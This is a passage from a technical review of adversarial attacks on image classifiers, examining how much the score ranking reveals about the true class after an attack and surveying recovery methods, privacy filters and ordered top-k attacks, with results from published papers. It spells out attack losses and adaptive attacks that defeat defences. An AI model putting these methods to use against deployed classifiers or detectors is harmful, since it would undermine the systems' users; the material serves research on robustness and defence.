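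The least-likely attack often missed its target. If it had always succeeded, the new label's mean rank before the attack would have been 1,000. The mean was 594, so at most about 59% of the fooled images ended with the target on top. The figure of 90 therefore covers both images that reached the target and images that changed to another label by accident.

Large steps probably explain why the margin loss left the old label at an average rank of 22 rather than close to 2. Carlini and Wagner changed the label of Inception v3 with an average maximum pixel change of 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is about the size of one PGD step here. If ResNet-152 is similarly sensitive, a single step can carry an image well past the decision boundary before the loss reaches its floor.

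Larger allowances make the difference between the losses clearer. On a network that had undergone a form of adversarial training, Ganeshan and colleagues raised the allowance from 8 to 16 and the number of steps from five to ten. The old label's mean rank after the attack rose from 78 to 302 with untargeted cross-entropy, but only from 11 to 15 with the margin loss. The change had much more effect with cross-entropy because that loss keeps pushing on the true class, while the margin loss eventually stops.

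The same mean rank can come from very different distributions, though. If an attack leaves the true class second in 90% of cases and spreads the rest evenly over places 3 to 401, the mean rank is 22 and the uncertainty about the true class's place is about 1.3 bits. An even spread over places 2 to 42 has the same mean, but the uncertainty is about 5.4 bits, and the second-ranked class is the true one in only about 2% of cases.

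The fooling rate at K is less affected by this problem because Mopuri and colleagues stopped at K = 100, which keeps a few very deep ranks from dominating. They summarised each attack by the area under the curve, where values near 1 mean that the old label almost always fell outside the top 100. On ResNet-152, PGD scored 0.71, an iterative least-likely attack 0.43, the single-step *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) 0.19, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack 0.02 each. Ranking the attacks by their means gives the same order.

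A random order of the other 999 classes would give the old label a mean rank of 501. The mean of 247 on ResNet-152 is much nearer the top, but on Inception v3 untargeted cross-entropy pushed the old label to a mean of 525, slightly lower than random. Ganeshan and colleagues' own attack, which disrupts the network's internal features, pushed it lower still on both networks. A very low rank can still reveal the true class, because if an attack reliably put that class last, a reader who knew this could identify it from its position.

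The networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2018, so the ranks may differ for current classifiers. The proof and the derivatives still apply to any network with continuous logits and a softmax output.

### What the new label alone gives away

After an attack, the new top label may by itself point to the old one. Li and colleagues measured how often it does. Their method, *Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class* (PRAC), guesses the original class from the new top label and ignores the rest of the ranking:

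1. Attack a collection of images and group them by their new top label.
2. Within each group, average the softmax outputs that the network had given for the clean images.
3. For a newly attacked image, look up the group for its top label and guess the classes with the highest averages.

A lookup table can guess an attacked image's original class from the class it ends up in. If most images that end up as "dog" began as foxes, the first guess for "dog" is "fox". On a classifier for the ten digits, this lookup recovered the original prediction in 40% of cases after an untargeted attack, compared with 11% for a random guess among the other nine digits.

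The main experiment used 18,250 photographs from Places365 to build the groups and another 18,250 to test them. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Five random guesses among the 365 scenes would include the true one 1.37% of the time.

| Attack | True scene first after attack | True scene in the first five after attack | True scene in PRAC's first five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random target | 0.10% | 9.30% | 1.34% |
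| FGSM, least likely target | 0.01% | 0.70% | 15.42% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.72% | 64.06% | 32.82% |
| DeepFool | 42.54% | 82.59% | 36.48% |

Random targets give the clearest evidence of leakage beyond the top label. The attacker picks the new label regardless of what the photograph shows, so the label carries almost no information about the true scene, and PRAC does no better than chance. Any further information must come from the rest of the ranking. The true scene is in places 2 to 5 for 9.2% of the images, about eight times as often as it would be in a random order.

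Averaged over all images, the top label leaves about 8.51 bits of uncertainty about the true scene. Seeing the full ranking lowers this to at most 8.34 bits, a bound calculated by spreading the true scene's ranks as evenly as the figures allow. The guaranteed leakage is therefore small, at 0.17 bits per image. The actual leakage may be larger, because the calculation uses only whether the true scene ranked first, second to fifth, or lower.

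The pattern reverses when an attack targets the least likely class. The true class then drops out of the top five more often than chance would predict, but the target label offers a clue to it because the least likely class depends strongly on the original one. If "server room" is usually the least likely label for a photograph of a beach, then an attacked photograph labeled "server room" may well show a beach. PRAC uses this link.

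Anyone who holds the ranking can look up its top label as PRAC does, so the result only shows that reading down from the top is a bad strategy against this attack. The experiment doesn't test whether the rest of the ranking would help someone who already uses PRAC.

### Untargeted attacks on a network that was often wrong

The figures for untargeted FGSM are harder to interpret because the attack pushes down whatever the network predicted for the clean photograph, and about 46% of those predictions were wrong. If the true scene ranks first after the attack, either the attack failed or it displaced a wrong label and the true one moved up. The ten-digit classifier had few errors to correct, since it was right 97.35% of the time before the attack, and its top-1 accuracy after untargeted FGSM was only 1.40%.

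ResNet-50 ranked the true scene second to fifth for 47.34% of the attacked photographs, or 57% of those whose top label was wrong. The share for ordinary errors on clean images was not much higher, at 67%. The true scene was also in these four places more often than it was among PRAC's first five guesses, which suggests that the ranking reveals a good deal more than the new label alone.

However, PRAC may understate what the label alone reveals. It learned from an average of 50 photographs per new label, and it averages the network's clean outputs without using the true labels. The choice of method matters, since counting the original predictions in each group put the true scene in the first five guesses in 25.32% of cases, compared with 32.82% for PRAC. A better lookup could narrow the gap further. This objection doesn't apply to random targets, because a label the attacker chose at random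 contains no information about the true scene.

PRAC works against untargeted attacks because they tend to change the label to a class that already ranked close behind the original one. After untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, the new label was one that had ranked second on the clean photograph in 41.10% of cases and between second and fifth in 73.87%. When Li and colleagues required the new label to have a probability above 0.9 on AlexNet, the original prediction was in PRAC's first five guesses for 21.59% of the photographs, compared with 37.34% without the requirement. They believe that the stricter attack has to move to less closely related classes.

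The DeepFool row is a poor test of the boundary proof because the attack must have failed to fool the classifier on many images. Top-1 accuracy after the attack was still 42.54%, compared with 54.25% on clean images. The attack could have made some predictions correct by displacing a wrong label, but that could hardly explain the 42.54%, since the true scene had been in places 2 to 5 for only 30.73% of the clean photographs. Li and colleagues also report that DeepFool's new label had been the clean runner-up in 65.79% of cases, but all their shares for this attack on ResNet-50 are whole multiples of 1/38, so they may come from as few as 38 photographs. The 10,000 images that Mopuri and colleagues tested are much better evidence for where DeepFool leaves the true class.

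Some untargeted attacks move images of many classes to the same new label, which then gives PRAC little information about the true class. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that runs a small filter over the whole image. With one setting against a ResNet on ImageNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in the label "window screen". PRAC would make the same guesses for all of those images, so only the lower places in the ranking or the scores could help distinguish a fox from a harvester.

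## Recovering the true class from the scores

Attacks often leave traces of the true class in the scores, so someone who suspects an attack can try to recover that class. This may be a *defender*, who runs the classifier and wants the answer it would have given without the attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a driverless car that detects an altered stop sign. The car can't just reject the sign, because it still has to stop. It may also be an *observer*, who wants to know what a photograph shows after its owner has altered it to keep classifiers from recognizing the content. Defenders and observers can use the same methods, which differ in what they require.

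| Method | What it reads | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Take the runner-up | the score ranking | a way to detect attacks |
| Correct the logits | all logits | clean and attacked training examples |
| Add noise and compare | all logits, for many noisy copies | the image, repeated queries, typical score changes for each pair of classes |
| Attack the image again | the top label | the image, usually the network's gradients, a way to detect attacks |

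### Taking the runner-up

The simplest method replaces the top label with the second-ranked one. It should work well against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, which nearly always swaps the first two labels. It works badly against an untargeted cross-entropy attack that keeps pushing the true class down the ranking. An attacker who controls several places in the ranking can also defeat it deliberately.

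The rule also turns every correct top label into an error, so it is useful only with a detector of adversarial examples. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples* tested a detector that attacks each incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label, since adversarial examples usually need fewer steps than clean images. On ImageNet, one version flagged 99.3% of adversarial examples but also 12.4% of clean images.

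Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images are attacks. The detector flags 99 of them, along with about 1,228 clean images. Even if the runner-up is correct for every flagged attack, the rule fixes only 99 errors and creates up to 1,228 new ones. With these detection rates and a classifier that is always right on clean images, the rule reduces total errors only if more than 11% of images are attacks.

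### Training a network on the logits

Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, trained a single additional network to do both detection and correction. They used PGD to attack three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, each with 1,000 classes, and recorded the logits before and after the attack. The attack took ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

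The second network, or corrector, takes only the 1,000 logits as input, passes them through a hidden layer of 10,000 units, and outputs 1,000 new scores. In training, it received clean logits 30% of the time and attacked logits otherwise. The target was always the image's label, so the corrector had to learn when to keep the top label as well as how to replace it.

The main test used 1,000 images, one per class, that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack. PGD reduced its accuracy on them to 0%, and the corrector raised it to 75.4%. A corrector with a single layer reached only 41.9%. A single layer adds up the logits with fixed weights, so it can't treat the "fox" score differently depending on whether "dog" or "horse" ranks first. But adding more hidden layers made recovery worse.

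Li, Xie and colleagues also trained correctors on three other attacks and tested each corrector on all four. One of these attacks, the momentum iterative method (MIM), resembles PGD but carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 images that ended up with the correct label.

| Corrector trained on | PGD images | MIM images | DeepFool images | Carlini–Wagner images | Clean images |
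|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 | 96.5 |
| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 | 96.3 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 | 97.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 | 82.8 |

The last column shows how often each corrector turned a correct prediction on a clean image into a wrong one. The Carlini–Wagner corrector, for example, did this for 17.2% of clean images. On the full validation set of 50,000 images, the PGD correctors lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and by 4.1 points for VGG-16.

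The corrector's 76.1% on DeepFool images is surprisingly low. If DeepFool swaps the first two labels on ResNet-50 as reliably as it does on other networks, choosing the runner-up would recover nearly all of these images. But that rule requires knowing which images were attacked. The corrector has to infer this from the logits, and an attacked fox with "dog" narrowly first can look much like an ordinary dog with "fox" second. The same difficulty may explain why Carlini–Wagner images were the hardest to correct, since that attack also aims for the smallest change. Li, Xie and colleagues instead point to the attack's different objective, which makes the logits less regular.

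The corrector depends heavily on the attack it was trained for. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack reduces the recovery rate of a corrector trained on PGD from 75.4% to 10.3%, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the corrector to do this.

The corrector takes the logits as input, so these percentages don't measure what the ranking alone reveals. For example, PGD usually raised the average of an image's 1,000 logits. The corrector can use that average as a sign of an attack, but neither the ranking nor the softmax outputs reveal it. Training the same network on each class's rank instead of its logit would show how much the order contributes.

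### Evidence from unrelated classes

To find out which logits the corrector relied on, Li, Xie and colleagues calculated how a small change in each input logit would affect the corrected score of the true class, compared with its average effect on all the corrected scores. They listed the ten most influential classes for each test image and called the ten that appeared most often in these lists the *supporting classes*.

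For PGD, the most influential class was usually "manhole cover", whatever the photograph showed. When the researchers lowered the logits of all the supporting classes by 20, correction almost always failed, even on images whose true and wrong labels were largely unrelated to those classes. The corrector therefore relies heavily on the scores of classes other than the true one.

Some of the failures in this test could come from lowering ten logits by 20, which may produce inputs unlike any in the corrector's training data. A class that matters for nearly every image can't identify the true class by itself. A high score for "manhole cover" might show that PGD has altered the image, but the corrector still needs other scores to distinguish a fox from a harvester.

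For DeepFool images, the most influential class was always the true one. This fits the attack's design, which leaves the true class with a high score, and helps explain why correctors transfer unevenly between attacks. A corrector trained on DeepFool learns to promote a class that is already close behind the top label. PGD often doesn't leave the true class that close, so this corrector recovers none of the PGD images. The PGD corrector relies on the supporting classes, whose scores also respond to DeepFool, and it recovers 54.5% of the DeepFool images.

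Li, Xie and colleagues also measured how much the supporting classes of different attacks overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical. PGD and MIM scored 0.97, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner 0.92, and PGD and Carlini–Wagner 0.86. Correctors generally transferred better between attacks with more overlap. But overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why the Carlini–Wagner corrector recovered 73.5% of DeepFool images while the DeepFool corrector recovered only 19.2% of Carlini–Wagner images. The researchers suggest that DeepFool's patterns are simpler, so a corrector that learns the Carlini–Wagner patterns can handle DeepFool's too.

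### Whether the attack supplies the answer

One result suggests that some of the recovered information was never in the classifier's original scores. DenseNet-121 classified 74.47% of the clean validation images correctly, but after a PGD attack and correction, accuracy was 88.29%. Even if the corrector recovered every image that DenseNet-121 had originally classified correctly, it must also have found the true class for at least 54% of the images the network had misclassified. On clean logits, the same corrector lowered accuracy to 72.20%.

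The ResNet-50 figures support the same conclusion, although accuracy after correction (72.39%) stayed below the original 76.13%. If the 75.4% recovery rate from the small test holds for all the images that ResNet-50 originally got right, those images account for only 57.4 of the 72.39 points. The other 15 points would have to come from images it originally got wrong, so the corrector would have fixed about 63% of those errors.

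The attack is a likely source of the information the corrector uses. In the formula that Li, Xie and colleagues give for PGD, the loss depends on the image's label. An attack that uses the true label to decide how to change the image may leave a pattern that depends on that label, and the corrector could learn to recognize the pattern.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had found such an effect in networks trained on FGSM images. These networks classified new FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The paper defines *label leaking* as when a network correctly classifies an image altered by an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies the same image when the attack did not use it. On MNIST, an older network leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at the worst setting. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. It also vanished when the attack took many small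 steps, presumably because the resulting patterns were more varied.

PGD takes many small steps from a random starting point, so Li, Xie and colleagues were surprised to see a similar effect. It may have appeared because their task was easier. The earlier networks had to detect the pattern in pixels, while the corrector worked from one fixed classifier's responses to one fixed attack.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by using images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Suppose it labels a clean photograph of a fox "cat". A researcher attacks the photograph twice, once to push "fox" down and once to push "cat" down, and gives each set of logits to a corrector trained on that kind of attack. If each corrector outputs the class that its attack pushed down, the information came from the attack, whereas if both output "fox", it came from the photograph.

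This comparison doesn't work for images that the classifier gets right, because the true label and the predicted label are the same. For those, the researcher could take the pixel changes computed for an image of a fox and add them to a plain grey image. If the corrector still outputs "fox", the changes alone are enough to reveal the class.

The distinction matters to a defender because real attackers may know only the classifier's prediction. An attack based on a wrong prediction would write the wrong label into the image, and correction would tend to restore the original mistake. The 88.29% figure would be too high for such attacks.

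### Comparing the scores under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look at how the logits change when they add random noise to the image. They expected the difference between the top logit and the others to stay fairly stable for clean images, but expected noise to undo part of the attack on attacked images and raise the true class's logit relative to the top one.

Suppose an attack has made a classifier label an image of a fox as "dog". The table uses invented numbers to show the logits for the attacked image before noise is added and their averages over many noisy copies.

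| Class | Logit | Average logit with noise | Change relative to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| cat | 4 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| fox | 2 | 4 | +5 |
| horse | −1 | −2 | +2 |

"Fox" starts 6 points behind "dog" and ends 1 point behind, a gain of 5. It was third before the noise and is still not first afterwards, but it has gained the most. The method finds such classes in four steps:

1. For each class, calculate its average gain on the top label over many noisy copies.
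2. Subtract the gain that is typical of clean images for that pair of classes, and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Subtract a threshold, set for each pair so that only about 1% of clean images exceed it.
4. If any class is still above zero, flag the image as an attack and choose the class with the highest value. Otherwise, keep the top label.

The second step is necessary because two classes can gain on each other by different amounts for reasons unrelated to attacks. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 ordered pairs to calibrate.

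This version needs no attacked examples. Roth and colleagues got better corrections by adding a small classifier for each top label and training it on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had 96.2% accuracy on clean images and 2.6% on images attacked with PGD. The correction changed these to 96.0% and 92.7%. On ImageNet, where they report only detection, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD images and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 1.9% of clean ones.

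As with logit correction, accuracy depended on the type of attack. On a smaller network, the corrected accuracy was 89.5% for PGD, the attack used in training, and 77.9% for Carlini–Wagner, which the corrector had not been trained on. In the Carlini–Wagner test, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.8% to 89.7%.

Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images, at 0.37 on average compared with 0.27, so being unusually close to a boundary did not explain why they stood out. When they moved away from an attacked image in random directions, the probability of the original class tended to rise. They describe the attacked image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class.

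### When the attacker knows about the test

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who takes the noise into account. On the wide residual network, the detection rate fell to 71.4% and the corrected accuracy to 56.0%, still far above the 2.8% accuracy without the defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the same test did much worse against stronger adaptive attacks. Their first attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected 17% of the images. A version of the test that used ten kinds of noise and took more computation detected 10%. After they improved the attack, the detection rate was 0%, so attacked images were flagged less often than clean ones. The basic version of the method leaves an unflagged image with its wrong label, so it doesn't recover the true class.

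They attribute the test's original success to the attacks that Roth and colleagues used. PGD tends to produce images with unusually high confidence in the wrong label, while Carlini–Wagner tends to produce images unusually close to a decision boundary. The test detects both traits, but an attack can fool a classifier with images whose confidence and resistance to noise are both normal.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, including the noise test, and found attacks that got around all of them. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, so a defence that has passed its designers' tests may still fail. These results concern attackers with full access to the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the separate question of whether an attacker who doesn't know which test is in use could get past it by sending queries and adjusting the image.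 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues also leave open how well the noise test would work on an adversarially trained network.

Li, Xie and colleagues likewise say they do not know whether an attack could produce logits that their method can't correct. They measured their 75.4% rate on an attack that did not try to avoid correction, and the experience with the noise test is a good reason not to expect the same rate against an attacker who does.

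### Attacking the image again

If an attack has just carried an image over a decision boundary, a second attack may carry it back. Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, tested this with five attacks. They made 1,000 adversarial images with each attack, attacked every image again with each of the five, and counted how often the image returned to its original class.

The return rate depended heavily on the first attack. The table gives the rates for two first attacks, averaged over the second attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start.

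| Data set | Images from Carlini–Wagner | Images from BIM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.8% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 0.9% |

With FGSM as the second attack, 99.6% of the Carlini–Wagner images returned to their true class on MNIST, 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack is probably so easy to reverse because it is designed to make very small changes, which leave an image just past the boundary of its true class.

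*Rectifying Adversarial Examples* (2026) turns the idea into a method for recovering the true class. The method assumes that a detector has already identified the image as an attack. It then uses the network's gradients to change the image again, lowering the top label's score until a different label replaces it, and returns the new label. It requires no training and no limit on the size of this second change.

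The experiments covered seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination. Recovery from untargeted attacks was above 90% in every case. It was at least 97.9% for a speech classifier that recognises ten voice commands. For BIM on ImageNet, the return rate was 99.1% with FGSM as the second attack, whereas Worzyk and Kramer found an average of 0.9%.

The two results probably differ because the BIM images were at different distances from the boundary. In the 2026 experiment, the first attack changed an ImageNet picture by an average Euclidean distance of 0.235, and a second BIM attack needed only 0.001 to reverse the label, so the images had barely crossed the boundary. Worzyk and Kramer ran BIM with standard settings and adapted only FGSM to look for the smallest successful change, so their BIM images could have gone well past it.

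An image can be far from the original and still be close to the boundary. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the top label, changed ImageNet pictures by an average of 23.1, almost 100 times as much as BIM. A second BIM attack reversed the label with a change of just 0.0001. Recovery depends on where the attack stops. If it stops near the boundary, the original class should usually be the runner-up, so attacking again may achieve little more than reading the second label would.

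Choosing the runner-up and running a second attack can give different answers, because the runner-up is the class with the second-highest score, while a second attack searches for a nearby boundary. In the earlier linear classifier example, the cat boundary was closer than the dog boundary even though "dog" had the higher score. A second attack could therefore return to a true class ranked third if its boundary is the nearest.

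Targeted attacks show where recovery stops working. The researchers targeted the classes that ranked second to fifth on the clean image. The table gives the recovery rates on ImageNet, with FGSM as the second attack.

| First attack | Target ranked 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |
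| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Other classes can lie between the true class and an unlikely target, so a second attack may stop in one of them. It can also start in the wrong direction, even when the regions of the true class and the target touch. FGSM is especially hard to reverse because it moves in a straight line from a single gradient calculation. It changed the image by an average of 23.6 to reach the fifth-ranked class, compared with 0.33 for BIM.

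The researchers also compared their method with random noise. They made 25 noisy copies of each attacked image and took the most common label. At the best noise level they tried, this recovered the true class for 98.8% of BIM images on ImageNet, but for at most 42.1% of images from an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. Roth and colleagues, however, had found that noise generally doesn't return the original class to first place. Their PGD images had probably gone further past the decision boundary, so noise could raise the original class without ranking it first.

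Random noise moves an attacked image back to its original class much more often than the roughly 50% expected if the nearby boundary were flat. This suggests that the wrong class occupies a narrow bulge surrounded by the original class, which agrees with the cone that Roth and colleagues describe.

Clean images that the detector flags by mistake are a problem here too, because attacking a clean image usually produces a wrong label. With the detector described earlier, the system correctly labeled 98.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures but only 87.6% of clean ones. The experiments covered many attacks, but none were designed to resist a second attack.

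### Undoing a privacy filter

When the owner of a photograph protects it with an adversarial change, recovering the true class defeats that protection. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (2020) describes a method for hiding scenes that can reveal personal information, such as hospitals and places of worship. The method builds the change in steps, each using a randomly selected classifier and a randomly selected defence, such as JPEG compression, median filtering or a reduction in the number of colour levels. This is meant to produce a change that also misleads unfamiliar classifiers and survives such processing.

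Changing only the top label gives weak protection if the observer can see the next few labels. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection* (2022) therefore measures protection on Places365 by how often the top five labels are all wrong. By this measure, untargeted FGSM protected little more than a third of the photographs in the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues.

Even with a perfect score on this measure, the true scene might still be recoverable, because the new top label can point to it, as PRAC showed for attacks aimed at the least likely class. A stricter measure would count how often the best available recovery method finds the true scene.

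An observer has some advantages over a defender. A defender usually needs one answer for each image and must not cause errors on clean images. An observer may need only five possible locations, and can tolerate many mistakes when searching a large collection for photographs worth a closer look. The observer can also run the published photograph through any classifier they have, with full access to its logits and gradients. If the photograph owner's change doesn't mislead that classifier, the observer doesn't need to recover the true class.

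The observer also has the advantage of acting second. Once defenders publish or deploy a method, attackers can design around it, as happened with the noise test. With a private photograph, the owner has to act first. They can prepare for known recovery methods, but they can't improve the protection on copies that others have already saved, while observers can keep trying new methods on those copies. The adaptive attacks that defeated the noise test give the owner some hope, because they show that an image can be altered without leaving the traces a particular method relies on.

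Label leaking is also a concern for owners, since they know what their photographs show. A privacy tool that computes its changes from the true scene could encode that scene in the image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* recommends using the classifier's prediction instead of the true label when testing robustness, but this would help an owner only when the prediction is wrong, because when the classifier correctly recognises the hospital, its prediction is the true label.

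## Attacks that control the whole ranking, and guarantees against them

An attacker who wants the score ranking to reveal nothing has to do more than change the top label or push the true class down. Every possible ranking must be as likely for a photograph of a fox as for one of a dog, a cat or a horse. In the earlier notation, the ranking R must be statistically independent of the true class Y:

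P(R = r | Y = y) has the same value for every class y, whatever the ranking r.

This is equivalent to I(Y; R) = 0. Some attacks in this section come much closer to meeting this condition than others, and a proof about noisy images shows that small changes sometimes cannot meet it.

### What independence requires

An attacker could satisfy the condition by forcing the network to output the same ranking for every image, or a ranking drawn at random, independently of the image. Either way, a reader of the ranking learns nothing about the image.

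If all C classes are equally common, independence also makes the true class equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. Whichever class is in seventh place, for example, it is the true one with probability 1/C. The average rank of the true class is therefore (C + 1)/2, or 500.5 for 1,000 classes.

If the ranking is independent of the true class, the true class must sometimes rank first, so an attack that always produces a wrong top label cannot make the ranking fully independent. To a reader who knows about the attack, the label "dog" rules out a dog, which gives 0.42 bits of information with four classes but only 0.001 bits with 1,000. The rest of the ranking can still leak nothing more, provided the order of the other classes is unrelated to the true class.

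An even spread of ranks is not enough for this. Suppose an attacker always puts "dog" first and gives each true class its own fixed ranking:

| True class | Ranking after the attack | True-class rank |
|---|---|---|
| fox | dog, fox, horse, cat | 2 |
| cat | dog, horse, cat, fox | 3 |
| horse | dog, fox, cat, horse | 4 |

The ranks are spread evenly over places 2 to 4, but anyone who has this table can recover the true class every time.

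### Why last place gives the class away

An attack that always ranks the true class last reduces top-k accuracy to zero for every k below C, but anyone who expects this can recover the true class by choosing the last one in the ranking.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, designed a loss that has almost exactly this effect. It takes the cross-entropy for the true class y and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes. Each of these terms is −z_k + ln Σ exp(z_j), so the logarithms cancel and leave

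L = (average of all logits) − z_y.

Increasing L pushes the true class down with strength 1 − 1/C and every other class up with strength 1/C. With four classes (C = 4), the strengths are 0.75 and 0.25 at every step. Under ordinary cross-entropy, "horse" gets almost no push once "dog" has overtaken "fox", so "horse" can stay below "fox". The new loss raises "horse" as much as "dog", so "fox" eventually falls below both.

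Zhang and colleagues compared losses on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, using 20 steps and changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Average true-class rank out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Margin loss | 391.4 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | 491.0 |
| Feature-disrupting attack | 619.9 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 752.9 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 1,000.0 |

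The attack in the last row is perfect by the usual standard but the worst in the table by the independence condition, because the class ranked last is the true class. This holds even for images the network misclassified before the attack. There must have been some misclassified images, because the network's original label ended at an average rank of 979.6, not 1,000. The attack used the true labels, so it added information to the ranking that the network did not have.

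An attacker can produce nearly the same result with ordinary cross-entropy by dividing the logits by a constant before softmax. Dividing by 2 raised the average rank from 752.9 to 947.5, and dividing by 8 raised it to 999.6. A large divisor makes the softmax outputs almost equal, so the pushes on the wrong classes become almost equal too.

The true class moves up from last place if an observer processes the image. When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the attacked images, the true class's average rank rose from last to 201. On DenseNet-121, a network that the attack had not used, the average rank was 72. After the researchers added three techniques that help attacks carry over to other networks, the DenseNet-121 average was 483, close to the 500.5 of a random order. But ranks can average close to 500.5 without being spread evenly.

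An observer who has the altered photograph can collect many rankings by adding noise to it or running other networks on it. To hide the true class completely from this observer, the attack must make all these rankings, taken together, independent of the true class.

### Fixing the first k places

Some attacks specify part of the ranking instead of pushing the true class down. Zhang and Wu proposed the *ordered top-k attack* in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*. The attacker lists k wrong classes and tries to make them the top k classes in that order. If the list is cat, horse, dog, the logits must satisfy cat > horse > dog, and the dog logit must be higher than the logit of every class not on the list.

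Zhang and Wu built two versions, one of which extends the Carlini–Wagner margin loss. For each i from 1 to k, it adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring of the first i targets scores below any class outside those i. The penalties are all zero once the k targets are in the right order at the top, so the loss doesn't control where the true class goes below place k.

The other version, *adversarial distillation*, sets a goal for the whole output:

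1. Give the first target a logit of 10 and each later target 0.3 less than the one before.
2. Give every other class a much lower logit, based on how similar its name is to the targets' names.
3. Apply softmax to turn these logits into probabilities.
4. Change the image to bring the network's output close to these probabilities, while keeping the change small.

The goal depends on the targets but not on the true class, except that the true class can't be a target. If the attacker chose the targets at random and reached the goal exactly, the ranking would reveal almost nothing about the true class. In practice, the distance the attack minimises weights each class by the network's current probability for it. Classes with tiny probabilities barely affect this distance, so the attack can make it small without getting the lower places right.

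The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with randomly chosen targets. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps at each of nine settings for the balance between success and size of change. Size is the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1.

| k | Extended Carlini–Wagner: success | Size | Distillation: success | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
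| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

Controlling ten places took a change about seven times as large as controlling one. Even so, a change of 3.45 spread evenly over the image would alter each colour value by only about 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. Computing time limited the attack more than the size of the change did. With 30 steps per setting instead of 1,000, distillation succeeded for 81% of the images at k = 5 and for 0.2% at k = 10. Zhang and Wu report that both versions largely failed for k of 20 or more.

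### Plausible targets reveal more

The attacker's choice of target classes affects how difficult the attack is and what it reveals. With k = 5 and 30 steps per setting, distillation succeeded for 99.9% of images when the targets were the wrong classes that scored highest on the clean image, but for only 68.6% when they were the classes that scored lowest. With 1,000 steps it always succeeded, but the average change needed was 1.47 for the low-scoring targets and 0.65 for the high-scoring ones.

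The target classes that an attack can move to the top with the smallest change to the image also reveal the most about the true class. For example, a network that recognises an agama, a kind of lizard, may already rank "frilled lizard" and "common iguana" fairly high. An attack that moves those classes to the top removes "agama" from the first places, but a reader can still infer from the ranking that the picture shows a lizard. An attacker who wants to reveal nothing must choose targets without regard to the image, which requires a larger change to it.

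Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give a reason for attackers to prefer plausible lists. They imagine a medical tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment could replace "very high" with the ordered list "moderate", "low", "minimal". A jumbled list such as "low", "very high", "minimal" might make a doctor suspicious. A plausible list helps the attacker avoid detection, but it can still reveal the true class if the choice of list depends on that class.

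### Moving the features first

Paniagua and colleagues also found a way to control more places. Their method uses the fact that a network's last layer is linear: each logit is a weighted sum of *features*, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image, plus a constant. The required order is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the features. Finding the nearest feature values that satisfy them is a *quadratic programme*, a kind of optimisation problem with standard solvers. QuadAttacK repeats three steps:

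1. Compute the features of the current image.
2. Solve the quadratic programme for the nearest features that give the required order, with a small safety margin.
3. Change the image slightly to bring its features closer to those values, while limiting the total change.

Step 2 avoids a weakness of the extended Carlini–Wagner loss. Suppose the targets are classes 2, 3 and 1, in that order, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right order, so the attack only needs to move classes 4 and 5 below them. The older loss doesn't account for this and may disturb the order while pushing class 4 down.

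The table shows results for one setting and 60 steps. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B is a *vision transformer*, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| k | DenseNet-121: success | Size | ViT-B: success | Size |
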